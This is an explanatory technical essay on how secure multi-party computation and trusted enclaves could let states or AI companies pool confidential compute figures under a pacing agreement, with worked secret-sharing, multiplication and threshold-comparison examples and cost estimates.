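# Secure multi-party computation and trusted enclaves for pooled AI compute statistics

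## What is pooled, and who must not see it

Secure multi-party computation and trusted enclaves let several organisations compute a joint result from their separate figures without revealing those figures to each other. In multi-party computation (MPC), the organisations run a cryptographic protocol on pieces of each number, and every piece looks random until someone combines enough of them. An enclave is a protected area of a processor, meant to be closed even to the machine's owner, that takes in the figures, runs an agreed program and releases only the answer. With either method, states and AI companies could in principle learn how much computing power ("compute") goes into AI in total, or whether the total has passed an agreed limit, while each keeps its own number secret.

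In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for "pacing" AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean moderating when systems above a given capability level arrive. One way to do that is to limit compute, which requires numbers that companies and states mostly keep confidential.

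### The figures and their holders

A compute statistic is any figure about AI computing, and four kinds matter here: training operations, chip-hours, chip counts and power use. The number of arithmetic operations used in training is the most direct, but usually only the developer knows it, because it depends on how fully the training software used the chips. Chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour) appear in the developer's logs and, if the developer rents its machines, on the cloud provider's bill. The owner of the chips knows how many there are, and the seller knows roughly. A data centre's operator and its electricity supplier know how much power it used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by a panel of independent scientists, lists the number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption and their computational capability among the things an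 international system could verify.

Simple arithmetic links the four quantities. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. A developer that performs 3.1 × 10²⁶ training operations in a year therefore uses about 215 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 25,000 such chips running day and night. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of servers and cooling, they use about 300 gigawatt-hours of electricity. These are round numbers for illustration, and newer chips do much more per hour. Others can use the same arithmetic to roughly estimate a party's operations from its published electricity use, even if it keeps the operations secret.

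Adding figures from several parties also requires a common unit. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log the chip-hours of every workload and convert them to a single measure such as "H100-equivalents", since one company may run several makes of chip. To produce a pooled total, all parties would have to use the same conversion ratios. They would also have to agree on whether the cloud provider or its customer reports rented machines, to avoid counting them twice.

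### Why hide the part and want the whole

According to Harack's *AI Verification* (2026), companies are secretive because they fear competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage, and states because they fear other states will find weak points in their industry or military. The UN brief warns that even basic facts such as location or compute capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, raises the less obvious concern that verification might expose a state that is bluffing about its strength.

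Electricity looks harmless by comparison. But Hussain, McDaniel and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Sustainability in Data Centers*, list what fine-grained energy records can expose, including how an operator schedules its jobs, what goes into its prices, and even trained models. (One annual figure per company is far coarser than that, and should betray less.)

AI companies do withhold such data in practice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before its later training. Kaplan remarks that AI labs "rarely share this kind of data". On compute, Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 left out how much the company pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, an omission Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain about in *Anthropic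 Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. Outsiders can still make estimates. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That figure is a loose guide to the number of operations used in training, because prices vary and the money also pays for serving customers.

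Some companies publish what percentage of their compute goes to different uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes such a measure. Safety work took about 6 per cent of research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Nobody can combine these percentages across companies, though, because the companies' total compute is unknown.

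The same parties have good reason to want the sum. A company that limits its own AI development wants to know that its rivals are not secretly racing ahead, and Harack argues more generally that a level playing field needs robust evidence that everyone complies. The UN brief argues that a common, trusted source of information about AI capacities would lower the risk of tension between states.

### An invented example

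Five input parties, which could be states or companies, report the compute they used for training in a year. They have agreed that the total should not exceed 650 units of 10²⁴ operations. All the figures are invented.

| Input party | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|
| A | 310 |
| B | 240 |
| C | 95 |
| D | 40 |
| E | 15 |
| Total | 700 |
| Agreed ceiling | 650 |

Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, or under 100 of these units, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A's 310 units would be enough to train at least three of them.

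The five might ask for the total itself, or for a threshold check, which reveals only that the total is above 650. Or they might ask for an anomaly flag, a yes-or-no signal that somebody's report disagrees with an expected pattern or with other evidence, such as a power bill.

The ceiling applies to the sum and sets no quotas, so none of these answers, including an excess of 50, shows who should have used less. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing scheme needs verified knowledge of both how much compute a company has and what the company does with it. A pooled total gives some information about how much compute the companies have, but none about how they use it unless the parties pool separate totals for each use.

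### The perfect clerk

Suppose the five could hire a perfectly trustworthy clerk. Each gives the clerk its figure in a sealed envelope. The clerk opens the envelopes alone, calculates and announces only the agreed answer, then destroys the papers and never reveals the figures.

Cryptographers define security by comparison with this imaginary clerk. Roughly, a protocol is secure if an attacker who takes part in it can learn or spoil nothing more than they could with the clerk in charge. MPC splits the clerk's job among several organisations so that no single one ever holds a readable figure, and an enclave does the job in hardware.

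Dean and Larsen's plan relies on a third-party auditor to check each company's disclosure, and Anthropic says it will give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems. Trusting outsiders like these may well be good enough inside one country, where a court can punish an auditor who leaks, and it is much simpler than cryptography.

Between rival states it is a harder sell. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call the difficulty the "recursive oversight problem": appointing an overseer creates another party, one that knows more than anybody else and could misuse what it knows. Hussain and colleagues are blunter about regulators, who in their account may be curious, may collude, or may face political pressure to "fudge" the data. Harack and colleagues give a historical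 case. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing the weapons inspectors of the UN Special Commission, out of concern that their findings about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack his regime. (The nuclear-test-ban monitoring network avoids the problem by sharing its data with member states, which is exactly what holders of compute figures want to avoid.)

### Who does what, and how they may misbehave

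Without the clerk, three roles share the work. An input party supplies a confidential figure, a computing party runs one of the servers for the joint calculation, and a recipient gets the answer. The roles can overlap, so A might supply its 310, run a server and also receive the total. *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026) describes a working system with these roles for collecting usage measurements. The client splits its measurement into pieces, servers at two separate organisations check and combine them, and the system outputs only the aggregate. With an enclave, one machine can do the computing parties' job, but its users then have to trust the company that made the chip.

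A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from every message it sees. (Hussain and colleagues use the older phrase "honest but curious".) A malicious party may do anything, such as sending garbled pieces, running altered software or quitting halfway. Parties of either type may also collude, so many protocols assume an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the computing parties follow the protocol and do not collude. Counting servers does not establish this, because the assumption is about the organisations that control them. If a single government can give orders to three companies that each run a server, the three servers are in effect one party.

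The semi-honest assumption is that parties follow the protocol but may try to learn each other's data. It is often reasonable for statistics about hospital patients, since hospitals have little to gain from a wrong answer. Parties to a compute ceiling have a strong incentive to falsify the result, so a design that relies on this assumption would be a weak basis for a treaty.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

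People who call a system "privacy-preserving" or "verified" often have only one of these in mind:

1. Do the inputs stay secret while the calculation runs?
2. Does the published answer give them away?
3. Did the computing parties do the calculation correctly?
4. Were the inputs true?

Input privacy means keeping each figure secret during the calculation, and output privacy means preventing anyone from working a figure out from the result. Input privacy does not guarantee output privacy. If only A and B took part, the total would be 550, and each could subtract its own figure to find the other's, however good the cryptography.

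The total can be wrong even when every figure stays secret. Computing parties could drop D and E from the sum and announce 645, which is under the ceiling. If A enters 250 instead of the true 310, the total comes to 640, which is wrong even if every server calculates correctly.

The perfect clerk only keeps the inputs secret and adds them correctly. The clerk would still announce 550 to A and B, and would accept A's 250 without checking it. MPC and enclaves imitate the clerk, so even when they work perfectly, they solve neither problem.

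Bluemke and colleagues similarly distinguish input and output privacy from input and output verification. Their "input verification" means proof that a figure came from a trusted source or has some particular attribute, which does not guarantee that the figure is true. Hussain and colleagues note that Volkswagen fitted roughly 11 million cars with software that misled the US Environmental Protection Agency during emissions tests. Those readings came from the right cars, so catching that kind of cheating takes outside evidence, such as the inspections, cameras and satellite images that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses.

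Bluemke and colleagues add a fifth item, "flow governance", which concerns who has the authority to change the arrangement. It deserves more attention than it gets, because anyone who can replace the question "is the total above 650?" with "is A above 300?" can learn about A alone without breaking any cryptography.

### What people have proposed, and what exists

The closest written proposal, by Hussain and colleagues, is about carbon. They want regulators and the public to be able to check the environmental footprint of data centres, and suggest that aggregators at different sites use MPC to compute joint figures without revealing any individual data point. They offer this as a direction for research, without a protocol or measurements, and note that it would require more computation and communication. They also name Google's Confidential Space as an example of an MPC platform, although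 by their description it keeps the data in an enclave.

Harack and colleagues go into much more detail, but on a different task, which is checking one state's computations against rules. In their design, a state's data centre produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that tie it to particular data without revealing the data. It later brings the data to a neutral data centre, which the parties have built and secured together and where neither can see the other's secrets. Agreed tests then run on the data there. The neutral data centre could also add up five numbers, but it was not designed for pooling. Harack and colleagues think this kind of verification is possible within a few years, given serious effort. Expert opinion on hardware-based verification between states varies much more widely. The UN brief reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

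Bluemke and colleagues describe a hypothetical consortium whose members share information about model safety and accidents. Each report would come with proof that its source is genuine, without revealing which member sent it. This is the paper's closest example to pooling, but the paper does not discuss compute totals.

Other recent designs apply to a single developer or operator. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that a training run met technical limits without revealing the actual parameters, which amounts to a threshold check on one party. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway device that records one cluster's traffic for later checking, and leaves undeclared compute out of scope. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*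 collects evidence from one operator's hardware and keeps it confidential because it contains business secrets and customer data.

A brief search in December 2026 found no system, in service or on trial, that uses either technique to pool AI compute figures from several states or companies. The closest example is a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which Harack describes. The participants inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks the approach could work at scale today for commercial models, and adding five numbers is much simpler than testing a model. Harack is less confident about state secrets, because if the United States or China tried hard to break the current hardware, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them".

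## Adding numbers that nobody may see

A total is the easiest thing to compute with MPC. It takes ordinary addition and a way to split each number into random-looking pieces, called secret shares. The calculation for the five invented parties fits on half a page.

### Cutting a number into shares

Additive secret sharing uses arithmetic that wraps around, as the hours do on a clock. The parties fix a number p and add or subtract it until each result is between 0 and p − 1. With p = 1009, adding 700 and 516 gives 207, and −64 becomes 945. Mathematicians call this arithmetic "modulo 1009".

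Suppose three computing parties run one server each, and A wants to enter its 310.

1. A draws two random numbers from 0 to 1008, with every value equally likely, and gets 512 and 871.
2. A chooses a third number so that all three sum to 310 modulo 1009. The first two sum to 1383, which wraps to 374, and 310 − 374 = −64, so the third number is 945.
3. A sends 512 to server 1, 871 to server 2 and 945 to server 3 over encrypted connections. A has nothing more to do.

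The other four parties do the same with fresh random numbers. Each server then adds up its column of shares and publishes the sub-total.

| Input party | Secret figure | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 | Share for server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 | 512 | 871 | 945 |
| B | 240 | 700 | 33 | 516 |
| C | 95 | 6 | 450 | 648 |
| D | 40 | 999 | 204 | 855 |
| E | 15 | 321 | 77 | 626 |
| Sub-total modulo 1009 | | 520 | 626 | 563 |

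The three sub-totals add up to 1709, which wraps to 700, the true total. This works because the order of addition doesn't matter. Each row sums to one party's figure, so the columns together sum to the total of all the figures.

The parties need a p larger than any total they could reach. If the true total were 1,050, these servers would announce 41. Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues, in *SEPIA*, a software library for pooling statistics about computer networks, use primes 62 bits long, which leaves room to count the example's 7 × 10²⁶ operations in billions. (Addition alone would work with any p, but other steps need division, which requires a prime.)

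Everything here assumes that the servers follow the protocol. If server 3 published 463 instead of 563, the total would be 600, which is under the ceiling, and nobody could detect the false value from the numbers.

### Why the shares reveal nothing

Suppose the operators of servers 1 and 2 secretly compare what they hold. They have A's 512 and 871, but A drew both numbers at random without regard to its figure, so they carry no information about it. The operators of servers 1 and 3 would also learn nothing, although A used its figure to calculate the 945. The missing share would be 871 if the figure were 310, and 661 if it were 100. Every possible figure from 0 to 1008 fits exactly one missing share, and A was equally likely to draw any of them, so the two shares they hold don't make any figure more or less likely.

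The published sub-totals are harmless for the same reason. They are themselves three random-looking shares of 700, and reveal only that number.

No amount of computing power changes this, because there is no code to break. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (2024) therefore calls MPC of this kind the ideal method where data must stay secret for a long time. The connections are weaker because, as Burkhart and colleagues acknowledge about their own system, the shares are protected in transit by ordinary internet encryption. That encryption depends on the attacker having limited computing power. An intelligence agency that recorded all three of A's transmissions and broke the encryption ten years later could add up the shares to get A's number. With only one number to send each year, A could avoid this by sending the shares by courier.

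The random numbers also have to be new each time. If A used 512 and 871 again next year, the operator of server 3 could subtract the old third share from the new one and learn exactly how much A's compute had grown.

Wrapping around p matters too. In a simpler example, the ICO's *What is secure-multiparty computation (SMPC) and what does it do?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, splits £10,000 of spending into shares of £5,000, £2,000 and £3,000. If shares are always positive and never wrap, whoever receives the £5,000 share knows that the total is at least £5,000. However, the ICO warns that a real system needs extra calculations to stop shares from leaking information.

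### Conversions and separate totals

Servers can also multiply a figure by a public number without talking to each other, since tripling every share triples the figure. This would help convert different chips to a common unit. Input parties could enter their chip-hours separately for each make of chip, and the servers could apply the agreed conversion ratios. To handle fractions, the servers can scale everything up by a constant and work in whole numbers.

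Each party could also enter a list of numbers, with one slot for training, one for serving customers and one for safety research, and the servers would add each slot separately. *A Secure and Privacy-preserving Protocol for Smart Metering Operational Data Collection* (Mustafa, Cleemput and colleagues, 2018) uses such lists to total household electricity by supplier. Each meter enters its reading in its own supplier's slot and zeros in the others. A share of zero looks as random as any other share, so the shares each server receives don't reveal which supplier a household uses. The servers exchange no messages while adding.

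### Shamir's curves, and servers that fail

Additive sharing works only if every server contributes. If server 2's disk fails, the shares on servers 1 and 3 are useless by design, and all five parties must start again.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, found a way round this. Shamir begins with an old puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open. With physical locks they need 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. Shamir's alternative is to hide the secret in a curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree t. To share a secret s, an input party draws random coefficients a₁ to aₜ and forms

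f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜxᵗ (mod p).

Server 1 receives f(1), server 2 receives f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), the point where the curve crosses the vertical axis. Any t + 1 servers can recover it with the formula

s = Σ λᵢ f(i), where λᵢ is the product of j / (j − i) over all the other servers j taking part.

With only t points, every possible secret fits exactly one curve, so t servers together learn nothing.

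The scheme works for totals because adding the shares also adds the curves. With three servers and t = 1, each figure becomes a straight line. A draws the slope 777 and sends the servers 78, 855 and 623, the values of 310 + 777x modulo 1009 at x = 1, 2 and 3. If the others draw slopes of 402, 58, 913 and 266, the servers' sub-totals are 89, 487 and 885. The formula for servers 1 and 2 gives 2 × 89 − 487 = −309, which wraps to 700. If server 1 has failed, servers 2 and 3 give the same result, 3 × 487 − 2 × 885 = −309.

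The drawback is that any group of servers able to recover the total can also recover A's 310. With additive sharing among three servers, all three must collude to expose a figure, whereas in this example two are enough. With n servers, t + 1 can expose a figure and n − t − 1 can fail, so each extra failure the system can survive reduces by one the number of servers that must collude. Burkhart and colleagues set t just below half of n, which for nine servers means that five must collude and four can fail, although their system, SEPIA, does not yet use this tolerance for failures and they leave it as an extension. They need t that low because SEPIA also multiplies hidden numbers. For sums alone, the parties could choose t = 6 with nine servers, so that seven must collude and two can fail.

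Before adding, the servers must also agree on whose figures they are counting. If server 2 includes D's share and server 3 leaves it out, the total is meaningless. Publishing one total with D (700) and another without (660) would be worse, because anyone could subtract them to get D's figure, 40.

### Two other ways to add

Additively homomorphic encryption lets anyone add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the Paillier system, the public key is n, the product of two large primes, and an input party encrypts its figure m as (1 + n)ᵐ · rⁿ modulo n², with a random r. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the figures in their exponents, so the product is an encryption of the sum. One collector can multiply all five ciphertexts, and the holders of the decryption key decrypt only the product. Anyone with the whole key could read every figure, so several organisations each hold a piece of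 it and must decrypt jointly.

An input party that never sends its ciphertext is left out of the total. If the key is split with a scheme like Shamir's, the total can still be decrypted when some key holders fail. Collusion works much as it does with shares, because any group of key holders that can decrypt the sum can also decrypt A's own ciphertext. But each ciphertext is a complete encrypted copy of a figure, so anyone who keeps one can read the figure if the key ever leaks or somebody finds a fast way to factor n. I expect states to dislike that.

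The extra processor time is a smaller concern. Mustafa and colleagues consider it a drawback of homomorphic encryption because household meters are weak computers, but a national reporting office can use more powerful ones. *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) tested such a scheme with up to 200 participants, each contributing lists of 200,000 numbers.

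Pairwise masking needs only one server and no shared key. Every pair of input parties agrees on a secret random number, or mask, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts. A therefore sends the collector 310 with its four masks added or subtracted, modulo p. When the collector adds up all five messages, the masks cancel.

According to *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2026), an earlier pairwise scheme withstands up to N − 2 colluding users out of N. If C, D and E all work with the collector, the mask between A and B still hides A's and B's figures, and the coalition learns only that the two sum to 550. No method of adding can withstand more colluding users, because four of the five could always subtract their own figures from the total to find the fifth.

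The method is vulnerable to dropouts. If D disappears after exchanging masks but before sending its number, four masks have nothing to cancel them and the total is useless. In the tests in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026), where banks jointly train a model without sharing their data, leftover masks made the standard scheme fail when 20 per cent of participants dropped out.

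The usual fix is a second round. In *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Dropout and Collusion Resilience* (2026), the server announces which users remain. Each remaining user adds up the coded pieces it holds of the remaining users' masks and sends the sum to the server, which uses these sums to recover the combined mask and subtract it. This is in effect secret sharing of the masks, and it brings back the same trade-off between tolerating dropouts and resisting collusion. The schemes compared in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) are required to handle at most N − T − 1 dropouts in the second round if T users may collude.

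Much of this research is aimed at phones, which often lose their connection. But when five states report once a year, a state that goes silent halfway has probably done so deliberately, and the other four can agree on new masks and start again within minutes.

### What a sum costs

With secret sharing, every input party sends one share to every server, and every server sends one sub-total to the recipient. Five parties and three servers send 18 messages in total, and 25 parties and nine servers send 234. Each message holds one number of about eight bytes, before encryption and packaging. With pairwise masking, 25 parties form 300 pairs, and each pair must agree on its own mask.

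Burkhart and colleagues timed a sum of about this size in 2010. They used real traffic records from the Swiss academic network, with 25 input parties and nine servers, and added 21 separate statistics. Each run took less than 1.6 seconds on ordinary workstations with Pentium 4 processors, and each server sent 141 kilobytes. With lists of 65,535 numbers per party, a run took less than a minute and a half. These times assume semi-honest servers, and checks against cheating would make the runs slower.

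Those machines shared a local network, but distance should make little difference to a sum, which needs only one round of messages. A harder task, which also multiplied hidden numbers, involved ten input parties and five servers. It took 25 seconds with the machines at one site and 37 seconds with them spread around the world. Slower processors raised the time to 110 seconds.

More recent masking schemes are also fast. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) reports that its scheme, which adds intermediate servers, takes tens of milliseconds per round on the machine that produces the total. For an annual compute figure, any of these methods requires a negligible amount of computation.

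### Who should run the servers

The parties can therefore choose the number and location of the servers on political grounds. Burkhart and colleagues think that even organisations that distrust each other will agree on a few "most-trusted participants" or outside bodies as hosts. They also expect the hosts to follow the protocol, because hosts either want the right answer themselves or have paying customers to keep. That expectation is reasonable for network operators but not for parties to a compute ceiling. Rival states may also have no participant that they all trust.

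Another option is to hire commercial hosts. *SOCI^+* (2023) describes it as practical to assume that two servers will not collude if they belong to competing cloud providers. But competition offers little protection if both companies answer to the same government. The largest providers also rent chips to AI developers, so they have figures of their own to hide. Collusion can also be involuntary. *JOCONDE D2.1 Technology Survey and Analysis* (Pullonen-Raudvere, Kisand and colleagues, 2024) counts a party as corrupted whether it chose to cheat or was hacked. One skilled intrusion team could compromise three honest institutes if they all run identical software in the same data centre.

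The usual case for handing the work to a few outside servers is also weaker here. *SPIKE* (2022), a protocol for matching kidney donors and patients, uses two servers partly to reduce traffic between the participants, but computing a sum requires very little traffic anyway. Its other argument still applies, which is that parties that only supply data cannot use the protocol to spy on others, although they can spoil the result with bad data.

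Input parties get the strongest protection when each of them runs a server. If A to E each run one and use additive sharing, nobody can recover A's 310 without the share on A's own machine, so A does not have to trust the other four. With Shamir's scheme and t = 2, B, C and D could combine their shares to recover A's figure. Talviste (2025), in *MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics*, likewise says that hosting a server gives a participant the strongest control over its data, provided the protocol also withstands active cheating by a majority of the servers.

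The drawback is that every participant gets a veto, because any of them can stop the calculation by switching off its machine. Shamir, who had "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" in mind, warned that vetoes can paralyse a group and preferred to let a large enough majority act. For rival states, a veto seems a smaller problem than disclosure, because a state cannot take back a figure once its rivals have read it. If a sum stalls, they can repeat it the next day, and everyone will know whose server was missing.

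Smaller parties may not want to run a server. *JOCONDE*, a project that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, began in 2024 with the Estonian company Cybernetica, makes running one optional. The participants in each calculation choose the computing parties from a list of registered organisations, and may serve as computing parties themselves. They all sign a specification that names the servers and fixes the program. *JOCONDE D4.1 System Specification and Architecture* (Tali, Kisand and colleagues, 2025) requires that no single entity, including Eurostat as operator, can reveal the data unless the participants have explicitly agreed. In a compute agreement, D and E could each name an organisation they trust to run a server for them, and A, B and C could run their own.

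## Checking thresholds and flagging anomalies on hidden numbers

If the five publish their total of 700, A can subtract its own 310 and learn that the other four used exactly 390. If the servers instead run a threshold check and reveal only that the total exceeds 650, A learns that the other four used more than 340. Comparing a hidden number with a limit takes the servers more computation than adding hidden numbers.

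Andrew Yao posed the simplest version of the problem in 1982. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without telling each other how much they own. Yao showed that they can find out by exchanging messages, without a trusted third party, but the computation his first solution required grew exponentially with the length of the numbers.

### Why comparing is harder than adding

Servers can add hidden numbers because the sum of two shares is a share of the sum, but a single share does not show how large the hidden number is. In the earlier example, server 1's share of the total was 520, and it would have been just as likely to be 520 if the total had been 3. Whether the total is above 650 depends on all the shares together and on how many times they wrap round when added. *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance* (Wang, Chang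 and colleagues, 2026) describes comparison as one of the main bottlenecks in practical MPC.

An ordinary program can compare two numbers and choose its next step based on the result. Servers cannot do this with a hidden number, because anyone who saw which step they took would learn the result. *The UN Guide on Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Official Statistics* (UN, 2023) reports that in a design study for smartphone surveys, sums and counts were easy to adapt to secret sharing, but overhead rose quickly with each "if" in the program. The usual workaround is to calculate both outcomes, multiply the one that applies by a hidden 1 and the other by a hidden 0, and add the results. This requires the servers to multiply two numbers that none of them can see.

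### Multiplying two hidden numbers

Donald Beaver's 1991 method lets servers that hold shares of x and y compute shares of xy. It uses a prepared "triple" of hidden numbers, a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab.

1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y.
2. The servers publish the results and add them up, which reveals d = x − a and e = y − b.
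3. Each server multiplies its shares of b and a by the public numbers d and e, and adds its share of c. One server also adds the public product de.

The servers now hold shares of c + db + ea + de. This equals xy, because x = a + d, y = b + e and c = ab.

For example, a cloud provider enters 12 (thousand chips) and its customer enters 35 (hours), and neither wants to show the other its number. Modulo 1009, with a = 401 and b = 77, c is 607. The servers publish d = 620 and e = 967. The four terms are 607, 317, 311 and 194, which add up to 1429 and wrap to 420, matching 12 × 35 = 420 thousand chip-hours. The published 620 and 967 reveal nothing about the inputs, because a and b were random. As with shares, the random numbers have to be new each time, so the servers must use each triple only once.

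The servers can generate the triples together using heavier cryptography, but according to Wang and colleagues, preparing the random material for comparisons can take several or even dozens of times the resources of the comparison itself. Many recent systems therefore use a dealer, an outside party that hands out the triples beforehand and never sees any real data. But the dealer knows a and every server knows d, so a dealer who colludes with any one server can work out x. If A to E each run a server so as not to depend on the others, using a dealer means they all have to trust a single organisation again. Rival states would probably do better to use the heavier cryptography.

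Servers that use Shamir's curves can multiply hidden numbers without triples. *Sharing The Secret* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three servers and two secrets, each hidden in a parabola. Each server can multiply its two points to get a point on the product of the two curves. But that product has degree four, so it takes five points to determine, and there are only three servers. The servers therefore exchange another round of messages to bring the degree back down. With n servers and curves of degree t, the product has degree 2t and takes 2t + 1 points to determine, which is why Burkhart and colleagues keep t below half of n.

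### From multiplication to comparison

To check the ceiling, the servers subtract the hidden total from 650 and test whether the result is negative. This time they count modulo 2048, a power of two, because the method works on binary digits. Numbers from 1024 to 2047 represent negative numbers, so if the total is 700, the result of −50 becomes 1998. The first of the eleven binary digits is 1 exactly when the number is negative, and the servers must learn that digit without learning the others.

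The servers begin with a prepared random number r, which they hold both as shares of the whole number and as shares of each binary digit. They add r to the hidden difference and publish the result. If r is 1300, the sum is 1998 + 1300 = 3298, which wraps to 1250, so they publish 1250. The published number could be anything from 0 to 2047, because r could be anything in that range.

The hidden difference is now 1250 − r, where 1250 is public and the servers hold the binary digits of r in shares. As in subtraction by hand, the first digit of the result depends on the first digits of both numbers and on whether the remaining digits need a borrow. In this example r is 1300. Removing the first binary digit, worth 1024, from each number leaves 226 and 276. The servers compare the public 226 with the hidden 276, digit by digit, to find out whether to borrow.

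| Place value | 512 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public number, 226 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden number, 276 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same digit? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same so far? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 226 is public, and the servers hold the other three rows as shares. The last row falls from 1 to 0 at the place worth 256, where the two numbers first differ. The public digit there is 0, so the hidden digit must be 1 and the hidden number is larger. The subtraction therefore needs a borrow, and the first digit of the answer is 1 − 1 − 1, which is 1 modulo 2. The servers publish only this digit. Because it is 1, the difference is negative and the total is above 650.

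Most steps here are additions, which each server does alone. The last row of the table requires multiplying hidden numbers, because each entry is the product of all the "same digit" entries up to that point. For ten digits, this takes about four rounds of messages if the servers multiply the entries in pairs.

### Garbled circuits for two parties

Two servers can also use garbled circuits, another idea of Yao's. They write the calculation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates such as AND, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. One server, the garbler, draws two random labels for every wire, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. For every gate, it makes a table with four rows, one for each pair of input labels. Each row contains the matching output label, encrypted with that pair. The garbler then shuffles the rows.

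The other server, the evaluator, receives the tables and one label for each input wire. These labels let it decrypt only one row at each gate, which gives it the label for the next gate, and so on to the end. It doesn't learn whether a label stands for 0 or 1 until the garbler explains the final one. For the evaluator's own input, the two servers use a protocol called oblivious transfer, which lets the evaluator pick one of two labels without seeing the other or revealing its choice to the garbler.

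In the example, each of the five parties splits its figure between two servers. Each server adds up its shares, and the circuit adds the two sub-totals and compares the result with 650. The comparison takes about one AND gate per bit, and so does the addition. Improved tables need 32 bytes per AND gate, so the tables for 64-bit numbers come to about four kilobytes. The number of rounds stays the same however long the calculation is, which helps when the servers are far apart.

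This basic form protects only against semi-honest servers. A malicious garbler could prepare a different circuit, such as one whose answer reveals a digit of the evaluator's sub-total, and the evaluator would not notice because it sees only random labels. In one stronger version, the garbler makes many copies of the circuit, and the evaluator opens some of them to check that they compute the agreed function.

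Other two-party protocols compare numbers without garbling. *TAMI-MPC* (2026) describes one in which the servers split the numbers into small blocks, compare the blocks by oblivious transfer, and combine the results with multiplication triples. Preparing the random oblivious transfers takes up most of both the computation and the traffic.

### What a comparison costs

Over long distances, the number of rounds matters most because each round takes at least as long as a message takes to arrive. Wang and colleagues list a protocol from 2006 that takes 44 rounds, one from 2009 that takes five, and their own, which takes two. With a delay of 100 milliseconds per message, 44 rounds take at least 4.4 seconds and two rounds take at least 0.2 seconds.

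The two-round protocol needs much more preparation. Going by its description, one comparison of 61-bit numbers requires each server to publish 124 numbers, or about one kilobyte. Beforehand, the dealer must send each server about 7,600 numbers, or 60 kilobytes. These figures exclude the extra data needed to detect cheating.

Wang and colleagues also timed a second protocol of theirs against Rabbit, a leading comparison method from 2021. They ran 10,000 comparisons at once on a single machine that simulated a local network with a 1-millisecond delay and a long-distance network with a 100-millisecond delay, limited bandwidth and some lost messages.

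| Length of numbers | Servers | Local network: Rabbit | Local network: new protocol | Long distance: Rabbit | Long distance: new protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 binary digits | semi-honest | 0.75 s | 0.27 s | 13.3 s | 6.1 s |
| 32 binary digits | malicious | 2.3 s | 1.1 s | 27.3 s | 11.4 s |
| 64 binary digits | semi-honest | 1.7 s | 0.75 s | 25.7 s | 13.1 s |
| 64 binary digits | malicious | 5.5 s | 3.1 s | 48.8 s | 26.2 s |

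Protection against malicious servers makes the runs two to four times slower, and distance between the servers makes them about eight to twenty-three times slower. Both methods used a dealer to prepare the random numbers. If preparing them without a dealer took fifty times as long as the slowest run in the table, 10,000 comparisons would still take about 40 minutes. A compute agreement might need one comparison a year, or a few hundred if it includes anomaly tests, so the parties can choose the most cautious settings without a noticeable delay.

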